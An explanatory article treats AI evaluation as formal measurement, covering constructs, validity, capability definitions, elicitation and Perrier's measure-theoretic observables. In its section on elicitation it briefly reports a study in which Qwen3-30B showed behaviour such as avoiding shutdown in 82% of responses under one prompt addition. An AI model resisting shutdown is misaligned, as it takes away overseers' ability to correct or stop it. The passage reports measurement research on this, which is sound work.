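# AI Evaluation as Formal Measurement: Constructs, Observables and Measurement Stacks

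## What is measured when an AI system is evaluated?

AI evaluation is the practice of finding out what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has on people. Evaluators mostly do this by giving the system tasks and scoring its responses. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. Measurement theory, a much older subject that spans physics, psychology, statistics and philosophy, studies when a number can represent a property of a thing. In the mid-2020s, several groups of researchers began to apply it to AI because developers, buyers and regulators were already treating evaluation scores as measurements but had rarely examined whether this was justified.

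In September 2024, OpenAI presented o1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* describes testing o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and recruiting experts with PhDs to answer the same questions. The model got 78% right overall and 93% in physics, against just under 70% for the experts, according to Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*.

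In the narrowest reading, 78% is the share of these questions to which o1 gave the expected answer, under one prompt and one scoring rule. Few people would dispute that or care about it for its own sake. The figure can also be read as an estimate of how o1 would do on other questions of the same sort, but only if the questions are a fair sample of some larger pool and o1 did not see them in training. Calling it a measure of "scientific knowledge" is a broader claim still. Since o1 averaged 78% but scored 93% in physics, it must have scored below 78% in at least one of the other two subjects. A single figure for scientific knowledge may therefore combine things that should be measured separately.

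The "graduate-level" label on such benchmarks can also lead people to treat the scores as evidence of reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) objects that benchmarks of this kind often report only the share of correct final answers. The paper defines reasoning as adaptive multi-step computation and distinguishes it from comprehension and memorization. A correct answer to a chemistry question could come from any of the three. OpenAI itself cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

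Scientific knowledge and reasoning are *constructs*, properties that an evaluator cannot observe directly and has to infer from what can be observed. An *observable* is a quantity that a stated procedure can assign to a system or its behaviour, such as the number of its answers that match the expected ones. The *instrument* is the whole procedure that produces the score, including the questions, the prompt, any tools the model may use, the scoring rule and the method of combining results. Changing how answers are sampled and combined therefore changes the instrument, even when the model and the questions stay the same. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 averaged 74% when OpenAI took one answer per problem, 83% when it took the consensus of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers.

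The raw reading of an instrument is an *indication*, and the value of the property that someone infers from it is an *outcome*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, a survey by the philosopher Eran Tal, gives the example of an object having a mass of 20±1 grams with a probability of 68%. This outcome is a claim about the object, with a stated uncertainty, whereas the digits on the scale's display describe only the scale. Likewise, o1's score of 78% is an indication, and a statement about its scientific knowledge would be an outcome. To infer an outcome from a score, statisticians often posit a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity in a statistical model that explains the pattern of right and wrong answers.

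*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements of an unchanged system give the same result. When people or other models do the scoring, it also includes agreement among the scorers, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats as a basic requirement for tests of AI agents. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. A reliable score can lack construct validity. For example, a model that had memorized GPQA would score about the same on every run, but the score would be useless as a measure of reasoning. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure in deployed systems, where an organization can consistently record and accurately report a metric that misses the capability an evaluator wants to compare.

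### Measurement and evaluation

Even a valid measurement does not determine whether a system is good enough. *The Nature of Evaluation Part I* (Scriven, 1999) defines evaluation as the systematic determination of "merit, worth, or significance". An evaluator reaches such a conclusion by combining factual premises, such as those about performance or impact, with value premises, which may come from law, professional standards, ethics or an assessment of what users need. Measurement can supply factual premises. Suppose that 78% were an excellent measure of scientific knowledge. A publisher that wants draft quiz questions for a teacher to check might find it sufficient, while a firm that wants unsupervised advice on handling laboratory chemicals might find it too low, even if the two agreed entirely about the measurement.

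The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction. Its *Outline* (2025), a plan for a proposed standard on AI testing, defines evaluation as using a documented method to determine whether, or how far, a target meets a set of criteria. Evaluation can draw on measurements, among other things, and testing is one of many evaluation methods. Many AI researchers use "eval" more loosely, to mean the test alone. The official vocabulary is not settled either. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a draft from August 2026, still invited comments on what testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean.

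Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) also start from decisions in *Position*, which treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social science measurement. People evaluate a system to decide whether to use, deploy or redesign it, and for that they need measurements of its capabilities, behaviours and impacts. The paper proposes a four-level framework for getting from a broad idea to a score. In practice, the link between score and decision is often weak. According to *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026), many organizations that adopt AI have no evaluation staff and use whatever tools are available. They then base decisions on numbers that look rigorous but give little guidance about where a particular deployment will fail. Some of those tools use labels taken from model development, such as "reasoning" or "helpfulness", which people there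 treat as self-explanatory.

### Four traditions

Researchers in other sciences faced these problems long before AI researchers did, and four bodies of their work are most useful here. The four overlap and are mostly compatible, since each covers a different part of measurement.

In the *representational theory* of measurement, a scale is a mapping under which relations among numbers mirror relations among the things measured. For length, "greater than" among numbers corresponds to "longer than" among rods, and addition corresponds to laying rods end to end. Numbers may also have relations that the things measured lack. Sixty is twice thirty, but an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. For AI systems, the relation to be represented might be "at least as capable as". A scale of capability would then be a function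 f such that f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when system a is at least as capable as system b. Such a function can exist only if any two systems are comparable and the relation is transitive, meaning that if a is at least as capable as b, and b is at least as capable as c, then a is at least as capable as c. A leaderboard cannot establish this by itself, because any list of percentages can be ranked even if the systems do not meet these conditions.

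*Metrology* is the science of physical measurement. Metrologists define units and *calibrate* instruments by relating their readings to a reference. They also maintain *traceability*, a documented chain of such comparisons back to a primary standard, with the uncertainty of each link. An engineer measuring a data centre's electricity use can rely on all of this. An evaluator of reasoning has no equivalent, since no laboratory keeps a reference model whose reasoning ability is known. Wallach and colleagues write that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed scores to check a measurement against.

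Psychologists have had to manage without such a reference for about a century, and *psychometrics* is the result. It infers hidden traits from patterns of answers. One of its simplest tools, the Rasch model, relates the probability p that a person answers an item correctly to that person's ability and the item's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A good fit between this equation and the data gives repeatable results, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it does not yet determine what the questionnaire measures. Such models also generally treat mistakes as random noise around a person's ability. A second paper titled *Position* (2025), which argues for grounding evaluations on a theory of capability, disputes that this holds for AI systems, because rewording, distractors and formatting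 shift their answers systematically. Errors of that kind need not cancel out as the test gets longer.

*Model-based accounts*, which philosophers have developed since the early 2000s largely by studying metrologists at work, emphasize the step from indication to outcome. They hold that measurement has two levels: a physical process, and a simplified model of that process that someone uses to infer the result. The same indication can therefore lead to different outcomes under different models. For example, GPQA questions have four options. If an evaluator assumes that o1 knew a share k of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.78, and k is about 71%. If the evaluator instead assumes that o1 never guessed but had seen a tenth of the questions in training and got all of those right, its success rate on the unseen questions is about 76%. Both assumptions are invented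 for illustration, and both fit the reported score, so an evaluator would need other evidence to choose between them.

### Perrier's programme

In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Elija Perrier, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, proposes combining these traditions with measure theory, the mathematics that underlies probability, into one theory for AI. He says evaluation has become "a sort of wild-west" of practices and results that nobody can compare. His first aim is to make both AI systems and the methods for evaluating them comparable. Another is to connect evaluations of frontier AI with quantitative risk analysis. Reliability engineers already have mathematics for estimating how often things fail, but it requires inputs with a known scale type, which a benchmark percentage with no stated meaning lacks.

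The remaining aim, a more philosophical one, is to show that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales that people choose. The AIME results give this some support, since o1's mathematical ability corresponds to 74% if "ability" means one attempt and 93% if it means the best of a thousand. A strict operationalist, for whom a concept is nothing more than the operations that measure it, would call these different capabilities. The question of validity would then more or less disappear, since a benchmark could hardly fail to measure what it defines. Perrier instead adopts what he calls methodological realism, the working hypothesis that AI systems have stable latent attributes, and he counts consistent and predictive results as evidence for them. This is in some tension with his remark that what AI *is* depends on how people measure it. It seems more defensible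 to say that the choice of operations limits what an evaluator can claim about a capability but does not create the capability.

He gives four reasons why AI is hard to measure:

- **Many attributes.** Intelligence, robustness, fairness, interpretability and alignment overlap, and some lack a clear definition. Lengths add up according to well-understood axioms, but little theory explains how to combine or even order these properties.
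- **Changing systems.** Reliability presupposes that the thing measured stays the same between measurements. Further training or fine-tuning alters an AI system, sometimes in ways that an outside observer cannot see.
- **Indirect observation.** No instrument displays capability or risk. Evaluators work from benchmark results, usage logs, user surveys and the system's outputs.
- **Dependence on context.** Competence in one domain may not carry over to another, or survive a change in the kind of input that users supply.

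Other fields also measure things that change or can't be observed directly, and their results also depend on context. Pupils learn between exams, and psychologists have never observed intelligence directly. In physics, a measuring rod lengthens as it warms, but physicists can calculate the correction from an equation for thermal expansion. Evaluators have no comparable equation for how a new prompt format or a new group of users affects a score, and this seems to be where the analogy with physical measurement is weakest.

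Perrier's extended abstract sketches a "measurement stack" that divides an AI system into layers, from hardware to social context, but it reports no experiments and carries no example through to a numerical result. Perrier promises a more extensive treatment in an upcoming work, which did not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The public record lists one version of the abstract, submitted on 8 July 2025 and under review for a conference that year.

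Others have meanwhile developed many usable methods. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook by Truong and Koyejo (current edition 30 June 2026), treats evaluation as inference, in which one estimates a system's latent properties from its observed responses. Its core methods come mainly from psychometrics. The book covers validity, statistical models, reliability, efficient test design and the incentives of companies that optimize for benchmarks, and it includes projects for a university course. The earlier edition (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) left validity until its sixth chapter. The current one opens with it, and with the result that quite different underlying structures can produce identical responses, so test data alone cannot show what a test measures. A textbook and a course are fair evidence that the field is consolidating, but little evidence of how many evaluators work this way.

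The 2025 edition also lays out any evaluation as a table, with a row for each system, a column for each item and the result in each cell. The 78% for o1 is the average of one row. A row usually stands for a single model in a knowledge test, but in tests of AI agents it usually stands for a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that organizes its search, tool use and recovery from errors. The book's table for SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, has 134 such combinations and 500 tasks. Scaffolds contribute substantially to performance, so an "ability" that Truong and Koyejo estimate from such a table belongs partly to the scaffold.

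## How does an idea such as "reasoning" become something that can be measured?

Researchers use the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath to measure the mathematical reasoning of AI systems, but Wallach and colleagues point out that the two start from different ideas of what mathematical reasoning is. The description of MATH refers to "problem-solving abilities", while the description of FrontierMath refers to AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A system could be good at one and bad at the other. Education researchers disagree about what mathematical reasoning is, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about reasoning in general. Someone therefore has to choose a meaning before an evaluator can estimate how well a system reasons.

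Political scientists have long had the same trouble with democracy. Some define it by competitive elections alone, while others include social and economic equality. In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published a framework that separates arguments about what a concept means from arguments about how to measure it. Wallach and colleagues use a variant with four levels. The *background concept* is the full range of meanings people associate with a word. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that says which observable things reflect the concept. The third level is the measurement instruments, and the fourth is the measurements.

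Four processes link these levels. *Systematization* narrows the background concept to a definition, and *operationalization* turns the definition into instruments. *Application* means using the instruments on data. *Interrogation* means asking whether the instruments and results are valid, after which the evaluator may return to any earlier level.

### Counting demeaning text

The running example in Wallach and colleagues is an evaluator who wants to know how much text that demeans social groups a language model system produces. The evaluator first chooses the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Next comes a definition, such as text that has dehumanizing or offensive associations or otherwise threatens people's security or dignity. This is still too vague to count. Researchers who study such text, however, often define it by particular linguistic patterns, and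 the paper lists five:

- equating a group with an animal
- calling for people in the group to be treated like animals
- equating a group with an inanimate object
- giving a group the qualities of an inanimate object
- equating a group with a disease or disorder

For each pattern, the evaluator defines an *indicator*, a variable whose value is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. The systematized concept also needs a rule for combining the indicators, and here the rule is a plain sum:

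extent of demeaning text in an output = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Adding up these sums gives the total for a set of outputs. Under this rule, an output that compares disabled people to animals three times scores 3, while an output that calls once for treating them like animals scores 1, though many readers would find the second output worse. An evaluator who agrees could give the patterns different weights or state that the number measures only frequency, not severity.

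Operationalization includes deciding who or what counts the patterns. Sociolinguists can recognize linguistic patterns, members of the three groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers are probably the cheapest but may need more training. All of them need guidelines that define each pattern, with examples and counterexamples. The evaluator also has to run pilot studies to find instructions that annotators interpret differently. The instrument includes all of this, as well as the procedure for combining the counts. For example, if three annotators find two, two and five patterns in the same output, the mean is 3 and the median is 2, so the instrument needs a rule for which to use.

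The evaluator needs a population of outputs to which the instrument can be applied. Outputs from ordinary use would show how often a typical user is likely to see demeaning text. Outputs from people who deliberately provoke the system are more useful to a team developing safeguards. An unreleased system has no ordinary users, and the evaluator cannot simply replay messages that people sent to another system, because what people type depends on what the system has just told them. Some evaluators simulate users instead, but then they have to check that the simulated users behave enough like real ones.

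Interrogation can turn up faults in the concept or in the instrument. A colleague might notice that the five patterns leave out common slurs. People with disabilities might point out that the list also omits calling them "inspirational", a pattern they know well. More careful annotation would not fix either problem, since both lie in the systematized concept. A bug that leaves one pattern out of the sum is a fault in the instrument, and fixing it does not require changing the definition. Wallach and colleagues also want evaluators to consider consequences. A company that uses the counts to suppress demeaning text might block outputs that members of these groups want, such as help with writing about their own lives. Other checks statistically compare the results with those of other measures.

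Separating the concept from the instrument lets people who could not follow a scoring script still object to a list of patterns. According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, give only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalization about a group counts as one. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024), a framework for designing benchmarks that draws on educational testing, gives an example of what can result. One CrowS-Pairs item states that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. Both statements are true, so a model's preference for this item is little evidence that it tends to produce harmful stereotypes.

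### Amounts, instances and populations

A measurement can go wrong in ways other than having a vague concept. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes measurement tasks with a single template: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. Each of the four parts needs its own definition and procedure. The table fills in the template for two of the paper's examples, a mathematics tutor and a conversational search engine.

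| | Capability of the tutor | Risk from the search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Average | Prevalence |
| Concept | Performance | Stereotyping |
| Instances | Standardized test questions | The system's outputs |
| Population | The Korean CSAT mathematics exam | The current US deployment |

For the search engine, the choice of instance can change the result, because annotators may label an output differently when they also see the query that led to it. The population matters even more, because evaluators who want the prevalence of stereotyping in ordinary use but sample from adversarial testing are likely to overestimate it vastly. The amount has two parts, a target (the true share of outputs that contain a stereotype) and an estimator (the formula for estimating that share from a sample).

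The tutor example aims to evaluate mathematical reasoning, but the concept in its template is "performance", so an evaluator can fill in all four slots without defining reasoning. Its population consists of exam questions, whereas a tutor has to deal with pupils' half-finished and confused attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not help with choosing what to measure or deciding what to do about the result.

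### Three definitions of capability

Many evaluations concern a system's *capability* (what it can do) rather than its *propensity* (what it tends to do). Even when everyone agrees on what reasoning is, researchers define "can" in at least three ways.

The most modest definition is success under a stated protocol. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, uses it because "intelligence" has no agreed definition and may bring in assumptions from biology. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) goes further and writes the conditions into the definition. A capability there is the probability of success on a task when the evaluator has put the task's prerequisites into a certain state:

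Cap(X; a) = P(success on X, given that the evaluator sets the prerequisites to a)

Suppose a model has to calculate a growth rate from a chart, which first requires reading two bars correctly. Its "natural" capability is its success rate when it reads the bars itself. Its "intrinsic" capability is its success rate when the evaluator supplies the correct readings, and its "resilience" capability is its success rate when the evaluator supplies wrong ones. A model with a natural capability of 40% and an intrinsic capability of 90% would be good at the calculation but bad at reading charts.

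A more ambitious definition, which Perrier uses, treats a capability as a latent dimension, a hidden property that raises a system's success across many tasks. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) offers a related account, on which a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". This account relies on a distinction from cognitive science between competence and performance. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that competence in poor light, though their performance may suffer. Similarly, a model that fails with one prompt may still have the capability.

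The remaining definition is a probability of success above a threshold. In Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, the threshold is 12.5%, because a system at this level succeeds on average once in eight attempts. A system counts as incapable below about 2.3%, the highest success rate compatible with 128 failures in a row at 95% confidence. Tasks in between are "transitional". The paper calls 12.5% reliable, which seems generous, since a system at this level would fail all eight attempts about a third of the time. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead averages performance over a range of questions and prompts. A capability is present if this average is significantly above a baseline and remains so after minor rewording.

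These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Suppose a system solves a task in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so the system succeeds at least once in ten tries about 97% of the time. It will almost certainly count as able to do the task under a protocol that allows ten tries and requires only one success. It also passes the 12.5% threshold but fails a 90% one. The 97% figure matters to a programmer who can run tests on each attempt or an attacker who needs only one working exploit, while the 30% figure matters to someone who has to act on the first answer without being able to check it.

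The calculation holds for a single task but not for an average over many. Wang and colleagues give the general formula, in which Pᵢ is the probability of success on task i and k is the number of tries:

expected share of N tasks solved at least once = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − Pᵢ)ᵏ]

A benchmark that reports only the average success rate on one try cannot distinguish a system that has a 30% chance on every task from one that always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven. With ten tries at each task, the first system would solve about 97% of the tasks, while the second would still solve 30%.

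The choice of threshold also affects a dispute about training. Many developers now train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and researchers disagree about whether this creates new capabilities or only brings out existing ones. Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations. Success on the longer problems closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. In their five-step example, a model that succeeds on 30% of individual steps solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), and at 70% per step it solves it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). This moves the model from below their bound for incapability to above their threshold for capability, and they conclude that training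 can create capabilities. The same improvement would not count as a new capability with a threshold of 90%, which the model does not reach even after training, or with a threshold of 0.1%, which it exceeded before training.

### Where elicitation comes in

*Elicitation* means getting a system to show what it can do, for example by rewording prompts, adding worked examples or providing tools. Under the protocol definition, the evaluator has to state how this was done, and a new prompt strictly speaking means a new capability claim. Changing the prompt can have a very large effect. Hoscilowicz gave Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open-weight model, scenarios that might lead to behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. A judge model flagged such behaviour in 82% of responses with one short addition to the prompt and in 3% with another. These figures measure a propensity, but prompts also affect scores on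 ordinary tasks.

If a capability is a hidden property, elicitation is more like a background condition for observing it. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the core function that takes in a list of tokens (pieces of text) and gives a score to each possible next one. They treat the prompt, the sampling method and the software that splits text into tokens as background conditions. The exception is anything that stays fixed across all evaluations of a model, which can count as part of the model. This exception helps in deciding whether an agent's scaffold belongs to the system.

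Under the threshold definition, elicitation changes the probability of success, so the evaluator has to decide whether to count the best prompt or the average prompt. Suppose a system succeeds 95% of the time with one wording and 5% of the time with each of nine others. It passes a 90% threshold with the best wording, but its average is only 14%. A safety evaluator worried about determined misusers would probably care most about the best wording, and a company whose customers write their own prompts would care about the average. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes "latent" capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from "absent" ones, which a model can acquire only through training.

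The way evaluators elicit a capability can make a model look less capable than it is, or more. Liu and colleagues warn that some models respond badly to certain prompt formats, so giving every model the same prompt may disadvantage some of them for reasons unrelated to the capability being measured. They ask benchmark designers to describe and justify how they prompt or fine-tune each model, and to provide evidence that their choices work. Harding and Sharadin illustrate the opposite problem, too much help, with an imagined prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gets the right answer without doing any addition. For this reason they reject the simple rule that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under *some* conditions, although they suspect that most practitioners use it.

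The three definitions are compatible if evaluators use them for different purposes. A protocol yields a success rate, and a threshold turns that rate into a yes-or-no judgment for a particular purpose. The hidden property is a hypothesis about why success rates from different protocols correlate, and evaluators need it only to predict how the system will do on tasks nobody has tried.

### Does a capability exist apart from its tests?

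*Realists* about capabilities accept the hidden property and think a capability is a feature of the system, which tests can detect well or badly. *Operationalists* identify a capability with the operations used to test it, following a view that the physicist Percy Bridgman set out in 1927.

Operationalism leaves no room for a bad test, so it fits badly with how people judge capabilities in practice. Harding and Sharadin note that most of the capabilities people care about, such as organizing a particular user's calendar, have no benchmark, and that people judge them from performance on other tasks. They also describe how GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates because the scoring rule could not handle a superficial change in the format of its code. A strict operationalist would have to accept that the coding capability had declined. Switching to a more tolerant scoring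 rule would require a reason to think the new rule is better, and the obvious reason is that it comes closer to measuring what the model can really do.

Realism is hard to support with evidence because, as Hoscilowicz observes, several incompatible accounts of what happens inside a model can fit the same outputs. One such account is memorization. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that points to it: results on numerical tasks correlated with how often particular numbers occurred in the training data. Perrier's methodological realism relies on consistent and predictive results, but memorized patterns can also produce these if the new tests resemble the old ones. A realist's best answer is to design tests on which the rival accounts predict different results, for instance by changing the numbers in a familiar problem. Realism is therefore a reasonable working assumption for a given capability,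 but evaluators have to be willing to drop it.

Researchers also disagree about where to begin. Perrier holds that vague notions such as "understanding" must become measurable functions of a system's state before anyone can compare systems on them. He hopes that attention to repeatable procedures will move debates on from "nebulous concepts". Wallach and colleagues want people to debate what a concept means first, since every procedure assumes some meaning, whether or not anyone chose it. Their order seems better for contested concepts, because people who disagree about what understanding is will not agree that a test measures it merely because the test gives the same result twice.

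### Causes and composites

Systematizing a concept also requires specifying how it is connected to its observable indicators. Wallach and colleagues allow that the concept may cause the indicators or that the indicators may define the concept. Evaluators usually treat mathematical ability as a cause. They assume that a system gets algebra and geometry questions right because it has the ability, and they infer the ability from the answers.

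The Apgar score, which doctors and midwives use to assess newborns, is a composite. They rate heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and add the ratings to get a score from 0 to 10. The score summarises five signs that matter for deciding whether a baby needs help, but a low score does not cause any of those signs, such as a slow heartbeat.

The difference affects how evaluators should build a test. If one ability causes success on all the questions, systems that do well on one question should tend to do well on the others, and evaluators can replace one question with another without changing what the test measures. The parts of a composite need not be correlated, and removing one changes what the score means, as it would if midwives stopped checking the baby's breathing. A statistical model can estimate how strongly each question reflects an ability,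 but somebody has to choose the weights in a composite based on what the score is for.

On this account, the measure of demeaning text is a composite, because the linguistic patterns define it. A system that compares people to animals need not also compare them to diseases, so it would be a mistake to drop either pattern because it does not correlate with the other. The opposite mistake is to average a handful of unrelated tasks and treat the average as a hidden ability that will carry over to new ones. Operationalism is close to the truth for composites, since an Apgar score is whatever the procedure yields, but realism makes more sense for constructs that are supposed to explain success.

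### How benchmark designers define their concepts

The best evidence on current practice comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, November 2025), a review of 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by the language model GPT-4o mini reduced them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445. The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each paper, covering the phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

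Of the papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions contested, meaning that the phenomenon, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Roughly six benchmarks in ten therefore had either no definition or a contested one. A contested definition is still much better than none, since readers can at least see which meaning the designers chose. The reviewers also found that 61.2% of the benchmarks described their phenomenon as having several parts. This does not make these phenomena composites in the Apgar sense, because an ability can have sub-abilities and still cause success.

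Sampling was often weak. In 12.3% of cases, the designers took all their questions from sources that happened to be available, and another 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks. The AIME exam shows why this matters. Students sit it without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

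Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so for most of them readers could not tell whether a gap between two models was due to chance. Slightly over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure of its phenomenon.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This moderate agreement matters most for judgement calls, such as whether a definition is contested. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it contains nothing from 2025 or 2026. Still, reviewers' disagreements can't easily explain the low rate of statistical testing. The results also fit those of Liu and colleagues, who examined three prominent language benchmarks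 (BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM) in detail and found that poorly conceptualized capabilities were a common problem.

Bean and colleagues apply their advice to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Its designers present it as a probe of "informal reasoning" and attribute its difficulty to a mix of reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have liked to see how much each contributes. They also suggest having models answer with mathematical expressions, so that arithmetic slips do not count as failures of reasoning. They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics but are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning. When a phenomenon has no agreed definition, they recommend at least saying what it is not, for example that repeating memorized answers is not reasoning.

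### Objections to the extra work

Wallach and colleagues respond to several objections they have heard in conversation. Some people say that current evaluations more or less work and that everyone uses them. They reply that "more or less" is no longer enough now that companies deploy these systems in so many settings, and that without a standard process it is hard to see when two results are comparable. Others say they already think about their assumptions. Wallach and colleagues reply that writing them down should then take little effort and may reveal assumptions these people had missed.

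Wallach and colleagues answer a more technical objection, that researchers already check their instruments against labelled data. They argue that this covers only one narrow kind of validity, and that the labels may not have been validated either. For example, when crowdworkers label stereotypes, agreement with their labels is only as meaningful as their own ideas of what a stereotype is.

They answer the objection that AI evaluation is not social science by arguing that people use these systems for subjective, human tasks, so many of the relevant concepts involve society. The argument is convincing for stereotyping and helpfulness, but less so for a narrow skill such as writing database queries, where a program can check the result and people rarely disagree about what success means. They also say that evaluators can use the framework without consulting social scientists, although they recommend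 consulting them when the stakes are high.

The last objection is that getting machine learning researchers to adopt the framework will take a lot of work. Wallach and colleagues agree, and add that any change to current practice would. They compare the separation of concept from instrument with earlier separations in computing, such as IBM's decision in the 1960s to distinguish the logical structure of its System/360 computers from their physical construction. These precedents are encouraging, but Wallach and colleagues do not test the framework by comparing evaluations built with and without it. They also concede that in the social sciences a better understanding of a problem has often failed to produce better policy.

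## What can be observed in an AI system, and how do observations connect to a capability?

A systematized concept says which observable things reflect a construct, but the evaluator still has to be able to observe them. Someone who defines reasoning as multi-step computation, for example, needs to find something that differs between a system that works out an answer and one that remembers it. Perrier takes a formal account of what evaluators can observe from measure theory. In his definition, an AI observable is a measurable function:

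φ: (Ω, F) → (ℝ, B)

- Ω is the set of all possible states or configurations of the AI system.
- F is the collection of *events*, the sets of states that measurement can tell apart from the rest. It has to be a σ-algebra, which means that it contains Ω, the complement of each of its events, and the union of any sequence of its events.
- ℝ is the real numbers, and B is the collection of sets of numbers that mathematicians build from intervals by the same operations.
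- φ is a rule that gives each state a number.

The function φ is measurable if, for every set of numbers in B, the states that φ maps into that set form an event in F. So an evaluator who can only tell certain groups of states apart cannot observe a quantity that varies within a group.

Take a model that answers one mathematics problem, and suppose that it has just four possible states:

1. It works out the right answer.
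2. It remembers the right answer from training.
3. It tries to work out the answer and slips.
4. It guesses and gets the answer wrong.

An evaluator who sees only whether the answer is right can tell states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4, but can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. The events in F are then {1, 2}, {3, 4}, Ω and the empty set. The score is 1 in states 1 and 2 and 0 in the other two, so it is an observable. "Reasoned its way to the right answer" is 1 in state 1 and 0 in the others, so it is not an observable, because {1} is not in F.

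Now suppose the evaluator also sets the same problem with different numbers, which the model gets right only in state 1. The two results together separate {1}, {2} and {3, 4}, so F grows to eight events and reasoning becomes an observable. The model has not changed, but the evaluator can now distinguish more of its states. Each event also has a probability. If the model gets the original problem right 78% of the time, an evaluator with only that problem knows that states 1 and 2 have a combined probability of 0.78 but cannot divide it between them.

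The definition rules out quantities that nobody has tied to distinguishable states, which for Perrier include vague notions of "understanding" and "consciousness". It also makes observability depend on access. An outside tester of a proprietary model may see only its outputs, while the developer can also read its weights and logs. The developer's F therefore contains more events, and some quantities are observables only for the developer.

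Perrier calls Ω the ontology of the theory because it specifies what there is to measure, but he does not write it down for any real system. A state might consist of the model's weights alone, or it might also include the prompt, the earlier conversation and the tools the model can use. Most language models pick each token partly at random, so the same weights and prompt can give a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If the state leaves out the random draw, it does not determine whether the answer is right, so the observable has to be the probability of a right answer. If the state leaves out the users, their satisfaction is not a function of the state.

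Measurability is also a very weak requirement. If the evaluator in the toy case could tell all four states apart, every function on them would be measurable, including one that assigned them the arbitrary values 7, −2, 40 and 3. The number of letters in a model's name is an observable too. We can use the definition to identify ill-defined quantities, but we need other evidence to show that a well-defined quantity is meaningful.

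### Five layers

Perrier calls a measurement *direct* when someone reads the quantity from an instrument or record, and *indirect* when they infer it from other quantities. His direct examples include voltage, energy consumption and the values of a model's weights, and his indirect examples include success rates and user satisfaction. Whether a measurement is direct depends on what it is supposed to measure. Energy appears on both lists because a meter reads it directly but people also use it as a proxy for the amount of computing done. A success rate comes from simple counting and becomes indirect only when someone uses it to infer a capability.

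His measurement stack divides an AI system into five layers. At the *physical layer*, which covers chips and power supply, engineers can use ordinary metrology. One observable is the energy a system uses per query. An engineer measures the power the hardware draws, multiplies it by the time, and divides by the number of queries. If a group of chips draws 5,000 watts for two seconds while answering 20 queries, it uses 10,000 joules in total, or 500 joules (about 0.14 watt-hours) per query.

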